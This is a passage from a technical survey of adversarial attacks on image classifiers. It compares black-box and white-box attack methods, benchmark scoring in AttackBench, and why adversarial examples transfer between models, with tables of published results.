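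RayS also doesn't estimate a normal to the decision boundary, but it targets l-infinity and uses less geometry. It considers only perturbations that change every value in the image by the same amount r, up or down. It flips the signs in one block of the image at a time, starting with large blocks and moving to smaller ones. After each flip, a single query at the current r checks whether the model still misclassifies the image. If the model classifies it correctly, RayS rejects the flip, so most bad directions take only one query each. If the model still misclassifies it, a binary search finds a smaller r.

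### When the attacker can see scores

Scores let an attacker compare two images that have the same label, so the attack does not need to stay near the boundary. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, is a fixed-budget attack that uses scores to maximise the logit margin by random search. The l-infinity version starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each changing the colour values by +ε or −ε. It then tries a square of new changes at a random position and keeps the square if the margin improves. After clipping, each altered value is exactly ε from the original, so the attack searches only the corners of the allowed region. The l2 version uses pairs of squares with opposite signs.

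In results collected by Mahmood and Rathbun, Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, fooled a ResNet-50 on every ImageNet image tested, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and an average of 73 queries. RayS, which uses only labels, succeeded on 99.8% of images at the same limit, with an average of 574 queries. The two results come from different papers, which may have used different images, so the eightfold gap is only a rough measure of how much scores help.

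Boundary geometry can also use scores. *GSBA$^K$* first estimates a gradient at the original image from changes in the scores, and follows it until the label changes. This part is ordinary loss-climbing. The attack then finds a boundary point by binary search and estimates the normal there as

v = Σ F(x_b + zᵢ) zᵢ

Here the zᵢ are random low-frequency changes, and F is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. F replaces φ, so a probe far beyond the boundary counts for more than one just past it. The attack then searches along CGBA's semicircle.

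The better estimator accounts for only part of the benefit, and the better starting point may matter as much. If the boundary is flat and F changes at a constant rate, the cosine becomes roughly √(B/(B + d)). For 100 probes of a CIFAR-10 image, it rises from 0.14 to 0.18, about what a label-only attacker would get from 57% more probes.

The comparison with Square Attack used a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images for each type of attack. Both methods had the same l2 limit and query budget. The table gives success rates at a limit of 2 for untargeted attacks and 4 for targeted ones.

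| Queries | Square Attack, untargeted | Geometric attack, untargeted | Square Attack, targeted | Geometric attack, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.7% | 50.4% | – | – |
| 5,000 | 75.8% | 85.3% | 19.3% | 36.3% |
| 10,000 | 85.6% | 94.6% | 35.5% | 71.6% |
| 30,000 | 96.3% | 99.3% | 70.4% | 97.3% |

The geometric attack had no advantage over Square Attack at 1,000 queries but a clear one later, especially for targeted attacks. Its advantage was also larger when the perturbation limit was tighter. In untargeted attacks with a limit of 4, both succeeded on about 99% of images after 10,000 queries. With a limit of 1, the geometric attack succeeded on 76.8% and Square Attack on 58.1%. The comparison doesn't cover l-infinity, where Square Attack needs far fewer queries.

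### Comparing label-only attacks

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack using the same models, images and starting procedure. The table gives median l2 perturbations for untargeted attacks on two residual networks.

| Dataset | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
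| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

The Boundary Attack made little progress in its first 5,000 queries and then narrowed the gap. On a small MNIST network, the two attacks were almost level after 20,000 queries, at 1.50 and 1.48. Targeted attacks needed far more queries, and on ImageNet HopSkipJump's median was still 10.95 after 20,000.

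Chen and colleagues also report that on CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match the perturbation sizes of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. On ImageNet, they compared untargeted HopSkipJump with a targeted white-box attack, which has a harder task, so that result is less informative about how much an attack loses without access to gradients.

Mahmood and Rathbun's survey compiles published results without rerunning any attack. Mahmood and Rathbun warn that success rates are comparable only when the definitions of success match, since some papers count any misclassified image, however large the perturbation. Their figures for four attacks on a ResNet-18 all come from the SurFree paper, with 500 queries and an l2 limit of 30. SurFree succeeded on 90% of ImageNet images, GeoDA on 79%, QEBA (a version of HopSkipJump that samples from a smaller space) on 71%,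 and HopSkipJump on 56%. The survey's table lists these attacks as targeted, but its text describes SurFree as untargeted, which is much more plausible at 500 queries. The l2 limit is loose, as it allows a typical change of about 20 levels out of 255 in every colour value. In a separate comparison on ResNet-50, the median l2 perturbation after 1,000 queries was 8.16 for GeoDA and 16.05 for qFool.

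RayS's lead over HopSkipJump in the survey's l-infinity results seems too large. On a ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images and HopSkipJump on 19.9%. However, in Chen and colleagues' own tests on a ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median l-infinity perturbation was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so it must have met that limit on more than half of the images. Those tests used only 100 images from ten classes, and HopSkipJump's average of 750 queries in the survey suggests a much smaller budget. RayS is probably the better l-infinity attack when few queries are allowed, but its lead may shrink as the budget grows.

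*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (LGC) moves CGBA's search into the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image as a shorter list of numbers and decodes it again. The attack changes the code, decodes the old and new codes, and adds only the difference between the results to the original image, which avoids most of the blur that decoding introduces. The 2026 tests used 200 correctly classified ImageNet images per model and the same query budgets for every attack. The table gives average l2 perturbations for untargeted attacks on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT). Sign-OPT is a label-only attack that estimates a gradient from the signs of directional derivatives.

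| Attack | ResNet-50, 1,000 queries | ResNet-50, 10,000 | VGG16, 1,000 | VGG16, 10,000 | ViT, 1,000 | ViT, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 40.0 | 4.7 | 19.5 | 2.3 | 45.4 | 4.3 |
| HopSkipJump | 29.0 | 4.7 | 12.7 | 2.6 | 28.6 | 4.6 |
| CGBA | 23.0 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.2 | 1.7 |
| LGC | 7.3 | 2.4 | 12.0 | 3.1 | 11.0 | 3.1 |

LGC had the smallest perturbations in the table after 1,000 queries on all three models, but after 10,000 it led only on ResNet-50. A likely reason is that the compressed space makes the early search easier but excludes some of the smallest perturbations. LGC also depends on an autoencoder trained on ImageNet, so it uses information about images that the other attacks don't have.

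The older attacks' results call for some caution. CGBA did much worse than HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 after 10,000 queries and much better on the transformer, which could mean that its settings didn't suit the convolutional networks. HopSkipJump's median perturbation size on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries was 5.84, compared with 2.30 in Chen and colleagues' tests. Different images or a differently trained network could explain this gap, but perturbation sizes from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

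LGC's largest gains were in targeted attacks. On ResNet-50 after 10,000 queries, its average perturbation was 12.8, compared with 21.6 for HopSkipJump and 77.9 for CGBA. However, when its starting image doesn't have the target label, LGC adjusts the image's code with up to 50 gradient steps on cross-entropy. The paper doesn't state which model those gradients come from. If they come from the model under attack, those runs used more than the model's labels.

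## Comparisons under equal computing budgets

Papers that introduce a white-box attack usually report that it beats existing ones. AttackBench, which gives every attack the same budget, ranks DeepFool near the bottom, while SuperDeepFool, a direct descendant of DeepFool, outperforms competing attacks in its own paper. These results are compatible because AttackBench measures what an attack achieves with a generous budget, and SuperDeepFool's main strength is that it needs very little computation.

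### Why attack papers are hard to compare

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, blame unreliable comparisons on inconsistent models and metrics, unchecked code and uneven computing budgets.

Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks have different goals, so their results are reported with different metrics. Papers on fixed-budget attacks usually report the success rate at one ε, and papers on minimum-norm attacks often report the median perturbation. Suppose one attack fools 60% of images at ε = 0.5 and another has a median perturbation of 0.4. The second attack fools half the images at ε = 0.4, but its success rate at ε = 0.5 could be anything from 50% to 100%, so these figures don't show which attack is stronger.

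Attacks can use different amounts of computation even when they run for the same number of iterations. In AttackBench's CIFAR-10 runs, DDN used one forward and one backward pass per iteration. FAB used about 360 forward and 1,620 backward passes per image, which fits two forward passes and nine gradients per iteration, one for each wrong class. With 2,000 passes, DDN could therefore run for 1,000 iterations and FAB for only about 180. Restarts and searches over a constant, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack, add more passes that the iteration count doesn't show.

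### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, drawn from six software libraries and the original authors' code. Cinà and colleagues ran the implementations on five CIFAR-10 models and ran a selection of them on four ImageNet models, using default settings for nearly all of them. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. Once an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the search cannot progress further. The benchmark also records the smallest successful perturbation found, because some implementations return their last attempt instead of their best.

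Fixed-budget attacks must split the 2,000 queries among ten runs at different values of ε, which leaves about 100 steps per run. In l2, the search starts at ε = 1. If an image's threshold is 0.3, the attack succeeds at 1 and 0.5 and fails at 0.25. The remaining seven runs can narrow the interval between 0.25 and 0.5 to a width of about 0.002 by binary search.

To score an attack, AttackBench compares its robustness curve with the curve obtained by taking the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. Let ρ₀ be the model's accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ the smallest ε at which this combined curve reaches zero. Let A be the area under the attack's own curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* the area under the combined curve. The optimality score is

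(ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1, or 100%, and an attack that finds no adversarial example within ε₀ scores 0. The final score is the average over all models.

For example, take four images that the model classifies correctly, and two attacks:

| Image | Smallest perturbation by any attack | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
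| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | None found | 6 |

Here ρ₀ is 1 and ε₀ is 4. The area under a curve is the average perturbation size, counting anything above 4 as 4. The area is 2.5 for the combined curve, 2.625 for attack A and 3.125 for attack B. Attack A scores (4 − 2.625)/(4 − 2.5) = 92%, and attack B scores (4 − 3.125)/(4 − 2.5) = 58%.

Attack A's failure on the fourth image doesn't lower its score, because even the best attack needed a perturbation of size ε₀ there. The score can make large relative differences look small. If ε₀ is 1 and the smallest perturbation for most images is around 0.1, an attack whose perturbations are 20% longer still scores about 98%, so small gaps near the top of the ranking can matter.

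### DeepFool and FAB in AttackBench

Under l2, DDN and APGD tied for first on CIFAR-10 with an average of 92.9%, and DeepFool scored 40.6%. Under l-infinity, the top score was 97.6%, for a version of APGD that targets several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. DeepFool scored 46.8%.

APGD's tie with DDN shows that an attack with a fixed perturbation budget ε can be very good at finding small perturbations, even when its queries are split across ten values of ε.

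FAB isn't among the five best or five worst attacks that Cinà and colleagues list for either norm, but their appendix gives its score on each CIFAR-10 model. The table shows the l2 scores and averages calculated from them.

| Model | DDN | APGD | FAB | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.0 | 97.9 | 96.9 | 67.2 |
| Adversarial training with augmented data | 96.6 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 50.0 |
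| Adversarial training aimed at unseen attacks | 97.9 | 96.6 | 97.4 | 27.1 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 81.1 | 86.1 | 57.6 |
| Gradient masking | 83.2 | 92.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Average | 92.9 | 92.9 | 75.4 | 40.6 |

FAB's low average comes almost entirely from one model whose defence relies on gradient masking, which makes gradients misleading without removing adversarial examples. FAB still fooled that model on 98% of images, but with perturbations far larger than necessary. A likely reason is that boundary projection uses the size of the gradient to set the step length, whereas DDN and APGD use only its direction.

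Without that model, FAB averages 94.0% under l2, above APGD at 92.9% and below DDN at 95.3%. The pattern is similar under l-infinity, where FAB averages 78.3% on all five models. Without the gradient-masking model, it averages 97.8% and APGD averages 98.6%. FAB does less well under l1, where it averages about 84% on the other four models and APGD averages about 91%.

DeepFool's scores remain low when the gradient-masking model is excluded, at 50.5% under l2 and 58.3% under l-infinity. FAB also projects onto a flat approximation of the boundary, so this approximation can't be the main cause of DeepFool's poor results. DeepFool probably does poorly because it stops at the first misclassified point. On the ordinary network, its original implementation used only about 28 of the 2,000 queries allowed, while FAB used nearly all of them to improve on its first success.

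### How much the code matters

Different implementations of the same attack can get very different scores. Under l1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) about 26%. Cinà and colleagues trace the gap to the number of random starts. ART's version uses five for each ε instead of one, so it runs out of queries before trying the smaller values.

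On ImageNet, APGD from the AdvLib library scored 95.9% under l2 and 97% under l-infinity, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original code used cross-entropy. The loss alone probably doesn't explain gaps of almost 60 points, and some other difference in the code or the way it ran seems a better explanation for most of the gap. On CIFAR-10 under l2, the original code, with cross-entropy, scored about 2 points higher than AdvLib. *HO-FMN* also compared the two losses in APGD on three ImageNet models with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. Cross-entropy left lower robust accuracy on all three, by at most 1.5 points.

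Other large gaps have nothing to do with the attack's design:

- **Batch size:** APGD from the TorchAttacks library almost never worked when it processed many images at once. With one image at a time under l-infinity, it matched the original code, with a score of about 98.5%.
- **Rounding:** On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, AdvLib's standard DDN scored 82.4% and a version labelled "NQ" scored 98.0%. The label presumably stands for "no quantisation", meaning that this version skips DDN's usual rounding of pixel values.
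- **Crashes:** TorchAttacks' DeepFool could fail on a whole batch because of an indexing error, and Foolbox's l0 version of FMN crashed during projection.

Running times also depend on the code. In the main l-infinity tests on CIFAR-10, the original APGD took 711.5 seconds and PDPGD took 284.6 seconds. When the attacks ran on one image at a time, APGD was slightly faster, taking 10.0 seconds compared with 12.4 for PDPGD.

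Some of the benchmark's low scores look wrong. In the main tests on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, TorchAttacks' APGD had a success rate of 5.2% after one forward pass and no gradients, so its successes were presumably just images that the network already misclassified. Its score should be about zero by the formula, but the appendix gives 66%. DeepFool's 67.2% on the same network is more credible, because two separate implementations got that score with success rates of 96% and 100%.

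Default settings can also affect rankings. *HO-FMN* tuned FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule for each model. The table gives robust accuracy on the same three ImageNet models, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Model | FMN, default | FMN, tuned | Better of two APGD versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.9% | 59.7% | 60.8% |
| Second | 61.9% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| Third | 61.4% | 58.8% | 59.4% |

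FMN performed worse than APGD on every model with its default settings but better on every model after tuning, which requires extra runs of the attack on each model. A low score in AttackBench is therefore stronger evidence about an attack's implementation and settings than about the idea behind it. Cinà and colleagues also recommend testing new defences against attacks other than the ones researchers normally use.

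### SuperDeepFool's own tests

AttackBench does not include SuperDeepFool, so the evidence for it comes from its developers, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues. They tested it on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that is probably the same one used in AttackBench, since both groups describe theirs as a WRN-28-10 (a wide residual network) from RobustBench, a public collection of models for robustness research. The table compares the two sets of l2 results.

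| Attack | AttackBench score | Median perturbation | Gradient computations for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 98.9% | 0.10 | 100 |
| DDN | 98.0% | 0.13 | 100 |
| FMN | 97.6% | 0.11 | 100 |
| FAB | 96.9% | 0.11 | 100 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.0% | 0.12 | 90,000 |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 0.26 | 14 |
| SuperDeepFool | Not tested | 0.09 | 25 |

The two studies agree that DeepFool performed poorly. Its median perturbation was at least twice as long as every other attack's, and its score was far lower. SuperDeepFool had the smallest median perturbation and needed a quarter as many gradient computations as the fastest other attacks, excluding DeepFool. If each gradient computation also requires a forward pass, 25 gradient computations amount to about 50 queries, or 2.5% of AttackBench's limit.

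The results on ImageNet were similar. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, SuperDeepFool's median was 0.80 after 49 gradient computations. FAB reached 0.81 with 900, FMN 0.82 with 1,000 and ALMA 0.85 with 100.

These tables don't show what the other attacks would have found after 25 or 50 gradients. The closest comparison to an equal-budget test used an MNIST model with a strong defence. SuperDeepFool fooled it on every image with 52 gradient computations and a median perturbation of 1.37. ALMA also succeeded on every image and had a smaller median, 1.26, but it used 1,000 iterations. When ALMA was cut to 100 iterations, its median was about four times larger. The same cut lowered FMN's success rate from 89% to 68%. At least on this model, SuperDeepFool was much more effective with a small budget.

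Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues claim that SuperDeepFool consistently finds smaller perturbations, but their own appendix doesn't support this. It gives median l2 perturbations on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with the same final line search added to each attack:

| Network | SuperDeepFool | DDN | ALMA | FMN | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
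| Second | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Third | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.07 |

SuperDeepFool was clearly the best attack only on the second network. Without the added line search, its median on the third was 1.09, slightly worse than the medians of all four competing attacks. The evidence supports the narrower claim that SuperDeepFool usually comes close to the best attacks under l2 while using far fewer gradients.

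DeepFool's low ranking in AttackBench is therefore weak evidence of how SuperDeepFool would rank. But SuperDeepFool, like DeepFool, stops once it has a suitable misclassified point, so attacks that keep searching may overtake it with 2,000 queries. Testing SuperDeepFool in AttackBench would show whether they do.

### A faster AutoAttack

Speed is useful even when the goal is to measure robust accuracy at one ε. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and skips the later ones for any image on which an earlier attack succeeds. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced its targeted version of APGD, which they identify as the bottleneck, with SuperDeepFool limited to ten iterations. If SuperDeepFool's perturbation was longer than ε, they shrank it to fit. The table compares the original and modified versions of AutoAttack on six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with an l2 limit of 0.5.

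| Model | AutoAttack, robust accuracy | With SuperDeepFool | AutoAttack, gradients | With SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 82.3% | 82.1% | 1,259 | 600 |
| R2 | 76.1% | 76.1% | 1,469 | 668 |
| R3 | 63.4% | 62.2% | 1,240 | 432 |
| R4 | 67.6% | 68.4% | 934 | 715 |
| R5 | 66.4% | 62.5% | 846 | 614 |
| R6 | 67.6% | 63.4% | 721 | 511 |

The new combination needed 1.3 to 2.9 times fewer gradient computations. It was slightly weaker on R4 and about 4 points stronger on R5 and R6. Those two gains are surprising, and less dependable than the saving in computation, because the researchers also report that SuperDeepFool and targeted APGD fooled almost the same images in a test on 1,000 samples. A 4-point difference in that test would be about 40 images.

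A safer option is to run SuperDeepFool before all four original attacks. This can't make the evaluation weaker, since all four still run on every image for which SuperDeepFool fails. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that this combination was up to twice as fast as AutoAttack alone, with larger speedups at larger values of ε.

### Combining minimum-norm attacks

AttackBench scores attacks one at a time, but a careful evaluation would normally combine several. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a greedy procedure for combining minimum-norm attacks. Their pool contains FMN, APGD-min, ALMA, DDN, sigma-zero, PDPGD and a simpler variant of PDPGD. None of these attacks uses boundary projection.

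They started with no attacks and repeatedly added whichever block of queries raised the average optimality score most per query. They did this on 17 defended models and then tested the resulting combinations on 13 others. DDN received none of the l2 queries, even though it had tied for first under l2 in AttackBench.

The next table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The first column of results uses the optimality score, which covers the whole robustness curve. The other two use robust accuracy at the standard ε for each norm and dataset, such as 8/255 for l-infinity on CIFAR-10.

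| Norm | At least as good on the whole curve | At least as good at the standard ε | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The new combination improves on AutoAttack most clearly under l2. On one ImageNet model at the standard ε, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination. AutoAttack was slightly better under l-infinity at the standard ε, the setting it was designed for.

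The budgets in these comparisons were not equal. At the standard ε, AutoAttack used an average of 192 to 7,006 queries per image, depending on the norm and how easily the model was fooled, so its average was always below 12,000. But under l2, the new method also matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models with only 4,000 queries. To plot the whole curve, Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack at ten values of ε, and they joined the results with straight lines. This makes AutoAttack look slightly weaker than it is wherever the true curve lies below those lines.

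The results are also weak evidence against boundary projection. A pool without any boundary-projection attack usually did better than AutoAttack, which includes one (FAB), but the two combinations differ in many other ways. A score close to 100% means that the perturbations are close to the best ones this pool found, which may not be close to the true minimum. Nobody has checked whether adding FAB or SuperDeepFool to the pool would improve on them.

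### Rankings that depend on epsilon

Results at a single ε can also be misleading about which defence is better. Scionis and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks and the other only against l-infinity attacks. At an l2 limit of 0.5, the first had a robust accuracy of 58.9% and the second 70.3%, but the first does better once the limit is large enough.

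Defences often changed rank when the perturbation limit changed. When Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the 20 CIFAR-10 defences at ten l2 limits, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Under l-infinity, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places. Some movement is unavoidable, because a ranking at a very small ε mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images, and at a very large ε nearly every model has a robust accuracy close to zero.

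Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing an ε by dividing the area under each model's curve by the area under an ideal curve, which uses the largest perturbation that any of the models required for each image. On this index, the two networks that differed by more than 11 points at ε = 0.5 are almost level, at 60.4% and 59.5%. The rankings still depend on the choice of norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under l-infinity came 16th of 20 under l2, and the one that ranked first under l1 came 16th under l-infinity.

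Two models can have similar areas under their curves even if one resists small perturbations better and the other large ones, so the curves themselves are still worth reading. Comparing curves can also save computation. More queries can only lower a model's measured curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is below an older defence's curve after 12,000, running the remaining 8,000 queries won't reverse the result. This is a reason to stop testing the new defence, but it doesn't prove that the older one is more robust, because a stronger attack could lower the older one's curve too.

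## Transfer to other models

An attacker who can neither inspect nor query a model can build adversarial examples on a different model, the surrogate, and hope that they also fool the target. Loss-maximising attacks seem better suited to this, and much of their advantage comes from the size of their perturbations. They use the whole perturbation budget, while minimum-norm attacks stop just past the surrogate's boundary. A minimum-norm attacker could get the same benefit by making the finished perturbation longer.

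### Why a minimal perturbation often fails

Suppose two models have flat boundaries near an image. The surrogate's boundary is at an l2 distance of 1, the target's is at 1.15, and their normals differ by 20 degrees. A minimum-norm attack on the surrogate moves the image along the surrogate's normal and stops just past the boundary, at a distance of 1.02. This moves the image only 1.02 × cos 20° = 0.96 along the target's normal, which is less than 1.15, so the target still classifies it correctly. A fixed-budget attack with an l2 limit of 2 moves the image in the same direction but reaches 2 × cos 20° = 1.88 along the target's normal, so it fools the target as well.

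Any perturbation in this direction transfers if it is longer than 1.15/cos 20° = 1.22. Lengthening the minimal perturbation to 2 gives the same image as the fixed-budget attack, so the fixed-budget attack transfers better here only because its perturbation is larger. Real boundaries curve, so the two kinds of attack may find different directions. Only a comparison at equal size can show which method finds directions that transfer better.

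A longer perturbation also tolerates larger errors in direction. A perturbation of length r can cross a flat boundary at distance D only if the cosine of its angle to the boundary's normal is at least D/r. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, prove a result which implies that at most (r/D)² mutually perpendicular directions can meet this condition. The maximum is one direction when r = D, four when r = 2D, and 25 when r = 5D.

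They also counted these directions on handwritten digits, using perturbations of l2 length 5. With two fully connected networks, an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations fooled the surrogate, and 25 of them also fooled the target. With two convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2, so the space of perturbations that fool both models can be much smaller than the space that fools the surrogate.

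### A linear account of transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work out how much damage a transferred perturbation does if both models' losses are linear near the image. Let ∇L̂ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss and ∇L the gradient of the target's. With an l2 budget of ε, the best perturbation against the surrogate is

δ = ε∇L̂/‖∇L̂‖

The target's loss then rises by

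δ·∇L = ε‖∇L‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target would raise its loss by ε‖∇L‖, so the cosine is the share of the white-box damage that survives the transfer. In the worked case it is 0.94. The size of the target's gradient matters because, for a given margin, a larger gradient puts the boundary closer to the image.

Demontis and colleagues add a third factor that the formula leaves out, which is how much retraining the surrogate on a different sample of data changes its loss. If the loss changes a lot, the attack may reach a maximum that exists only in that surrogate.

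They tested the account by separating handwritten 8s from 9s. Targets and surrogates were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacks had l2 limits of up to 5. For every type of classifier, they compared a strongly regularised version, which learns a smoother function, with a weakly regularised one. The smoother versions had smaller gradients and were harder to fool directly. They were also better surrogates on average, and their loss varied less between training sets. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked almost as well. Attacks kept more of their white-box damage when the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned, as the formula predicts.

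In a second set of tests, on Android malware, the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but remove none. The main results were the same, except that random forests became much harder to fool. On the digits, tiny changes had been enough. For example, one decision tree checked whether a single pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

Demontis and colleagues also state that examples misclassified with maximum confidence transfer better than minimum-distance ones. They support this with a diagram and earlier papers, and note that the high-confidence examples need larger perturbations. All their own attacks maximised confidence, so their experiments don't test the claim. They found that examples from smoother surrogates transferred better at equal ε, so the benefit of a smooth surrogate doesn't come only from larger perturbations.

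### Small and large perturbations on ImageNet

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported an early large test of transfer between ImageNet networks. The test used 100 images that five networks all classified correctly. One attack used the Adam optimiser to minimise the correct class's probability, and changing only the learning rate produced either very small or very large perturbations. The table gives averages over networks that the attacker had not used. Size is the root-mean-square change to a pixel value on the 0–255 scale.

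| Perturbation | Size | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, low learning rate | 1.3 | 92% |
| Adam, high learning rate | 23 | 20% |
| Single gradient step | 23.5 | 18% |
| Random noise | 23.6 | 77% |
| Adam, four surrogates at once | 17 | 3% |

Both Adam attacks fooled their own surrogate every time, but only the large perturbations usually transferred. This is good evidence that size matters, although the higher learning rate may also have changed their direction. Direction clearly matters too, since random noise of the same size did far less damage. The attack on four surrogates transferred best despite using smaller perturbations than the other large-perturbation attacks, so it must have found better directions.

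Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, which seems hard to reconcile with so much transfer. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information*, later measured an average cosine of 0.016 between two Inception networks. If boundaries are flat and their normals are this poorly aligned, a transferred perturbation must be about 60 times as long as the target's minimum distance. Rony and colleagues found that distance to be roughly 0.3 in l2 for an ordinary ImageNet network, so the perturbation would have to be about 19 long.

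For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the small perturbations in the table have an l2 length of about 2 and the large Adam ones about 35. The estimate falls between the lengths of the perturbations that failed and those that succeeded. It combines different networks and ignores curvature, so the close fit may be partly luck. But it shows that perturbations can transfer often even when the networks' gradients are nearly perpendicular. A random direction in this space typically has a cosine of about 0.003, so 0.016 is still a meaningful alignment.

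A larger perturbation doesn't always transfer better on a real network. Liu and colleagues moved one image along VGG-16's gradient and recorded the label ResNet-152 gave it. The label became wrong after a small change, then switched back and forth between right and wrong before it stayed wrong.

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) used a white-box version of HopSkipJump to make examples very close to the surrogate's boundary. They tested these on 100 copies of the surrogate that differed from it only in their random starting weights. On average, the examples fooled 8% of the copies on handwritten digits and 36% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who uses minimal perturbations can therefore fail most of the time, even when they know the target's architecture and training data.

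Katzir and Elovici argue that transfer is so unpredictable that it poses little threat from attackers who cannot risk a failure. That conclusion is too broad, because their tests used examples right beside the decision boundary, which are the most sensitive to small differences between models. They did not test larger perturbations, and an attack by Liu and colleagues, crafted on four surrogate models, succeeded on at least 94% of images against every network it had not used.

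### How similar the boundaries are

Tramèr and colleagues directly measured the gap between models' boundaries. They moved each handwritten digit separately towards an adversarial example, the nearest digit of another class, and a random point, and recorded where the label changed for a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to the surrogate's boundary.

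In the adversarial direction, the neural network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and another neural network's boundary was a further 0.32 from it. To cross both, an attacker would need a perturbation about 20% longer than the minimum, much as in the worked case. When the target had undergone adversarial training, the gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63, but the total distance was still well below the attack's length of 5. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of defence mostly hides the gradient and hardly moves the boundary. Their conclusion applies to the early adversarial training they tested, and later methods have made transfer much harder.

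Liu and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of all five ImageNet networks in the same plane around an image. The regions with the correct label nearly coincided, even though the networks disagreed about labels farther from the image. VGG-16's region also had a small hole near the image, where only VGG-16 gave the wrong label. A minimum-norm attack would probably find such a hole, and the resulting adversarial example would fail to transfer.

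Adversarial examples can transfer between two models much better in one direction than the other. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) argue that similarity between the models can't explain this asymmetry, because similarity is symmetric. They attacked ImageNet networks with five gradient steps and an l-infinity limit of 15/255. Examples built on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, compared with 15.9% in the reverse direction.

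Transfer between models with similar boundaries can be asymmetric if one boundary is closer to the image. In the worked case, the attack could instead target the model whose boundary is at 1.15. A perturbation 2% longer than this has length 1.17 and moves 1.10 along the other model's normal, past that model's boundary at 1. The minimal perturbation now transfers, although the angle and the gap between the boundaries are the same as before.

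This doesn't seem to be the main reason for the result with VGG-13. Examples from ResNet-18 fooled DenseNet-121 49.2% of the time, so DenseNet-121 wasn't especially hard to fool. VGG-13 was a poor surrogate for every model except its close relative VGG-16, which it fooled 90.7% of the time. That fits the third factor in the linear account, a surrogate whose loss has maxima of its own. Wu and colleagues also found that irregularities in the surrogate's loss reduce transfer, and that deeper networks tend to be worse surrogates. On handwritten digits, about 63% of examples from their shallowest network transferred, compared with about 30% from their deepest.

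Another objection is that models with similar boundaries should make the same mistakes, but when Liu and colleagues used Adam to run targeted attacks on a single surrogate, another network assigned the intended label to at most 5% of the examples. The plots in the plane suggest that two networks can have similar boundaries around the correct class even if the classes on the other side differ. Those classes do match to some extent. Among images built on VGG-16 that fooled two networks, 13% to 40% got the same wrong label from both, out of 999 possible wrong labels.

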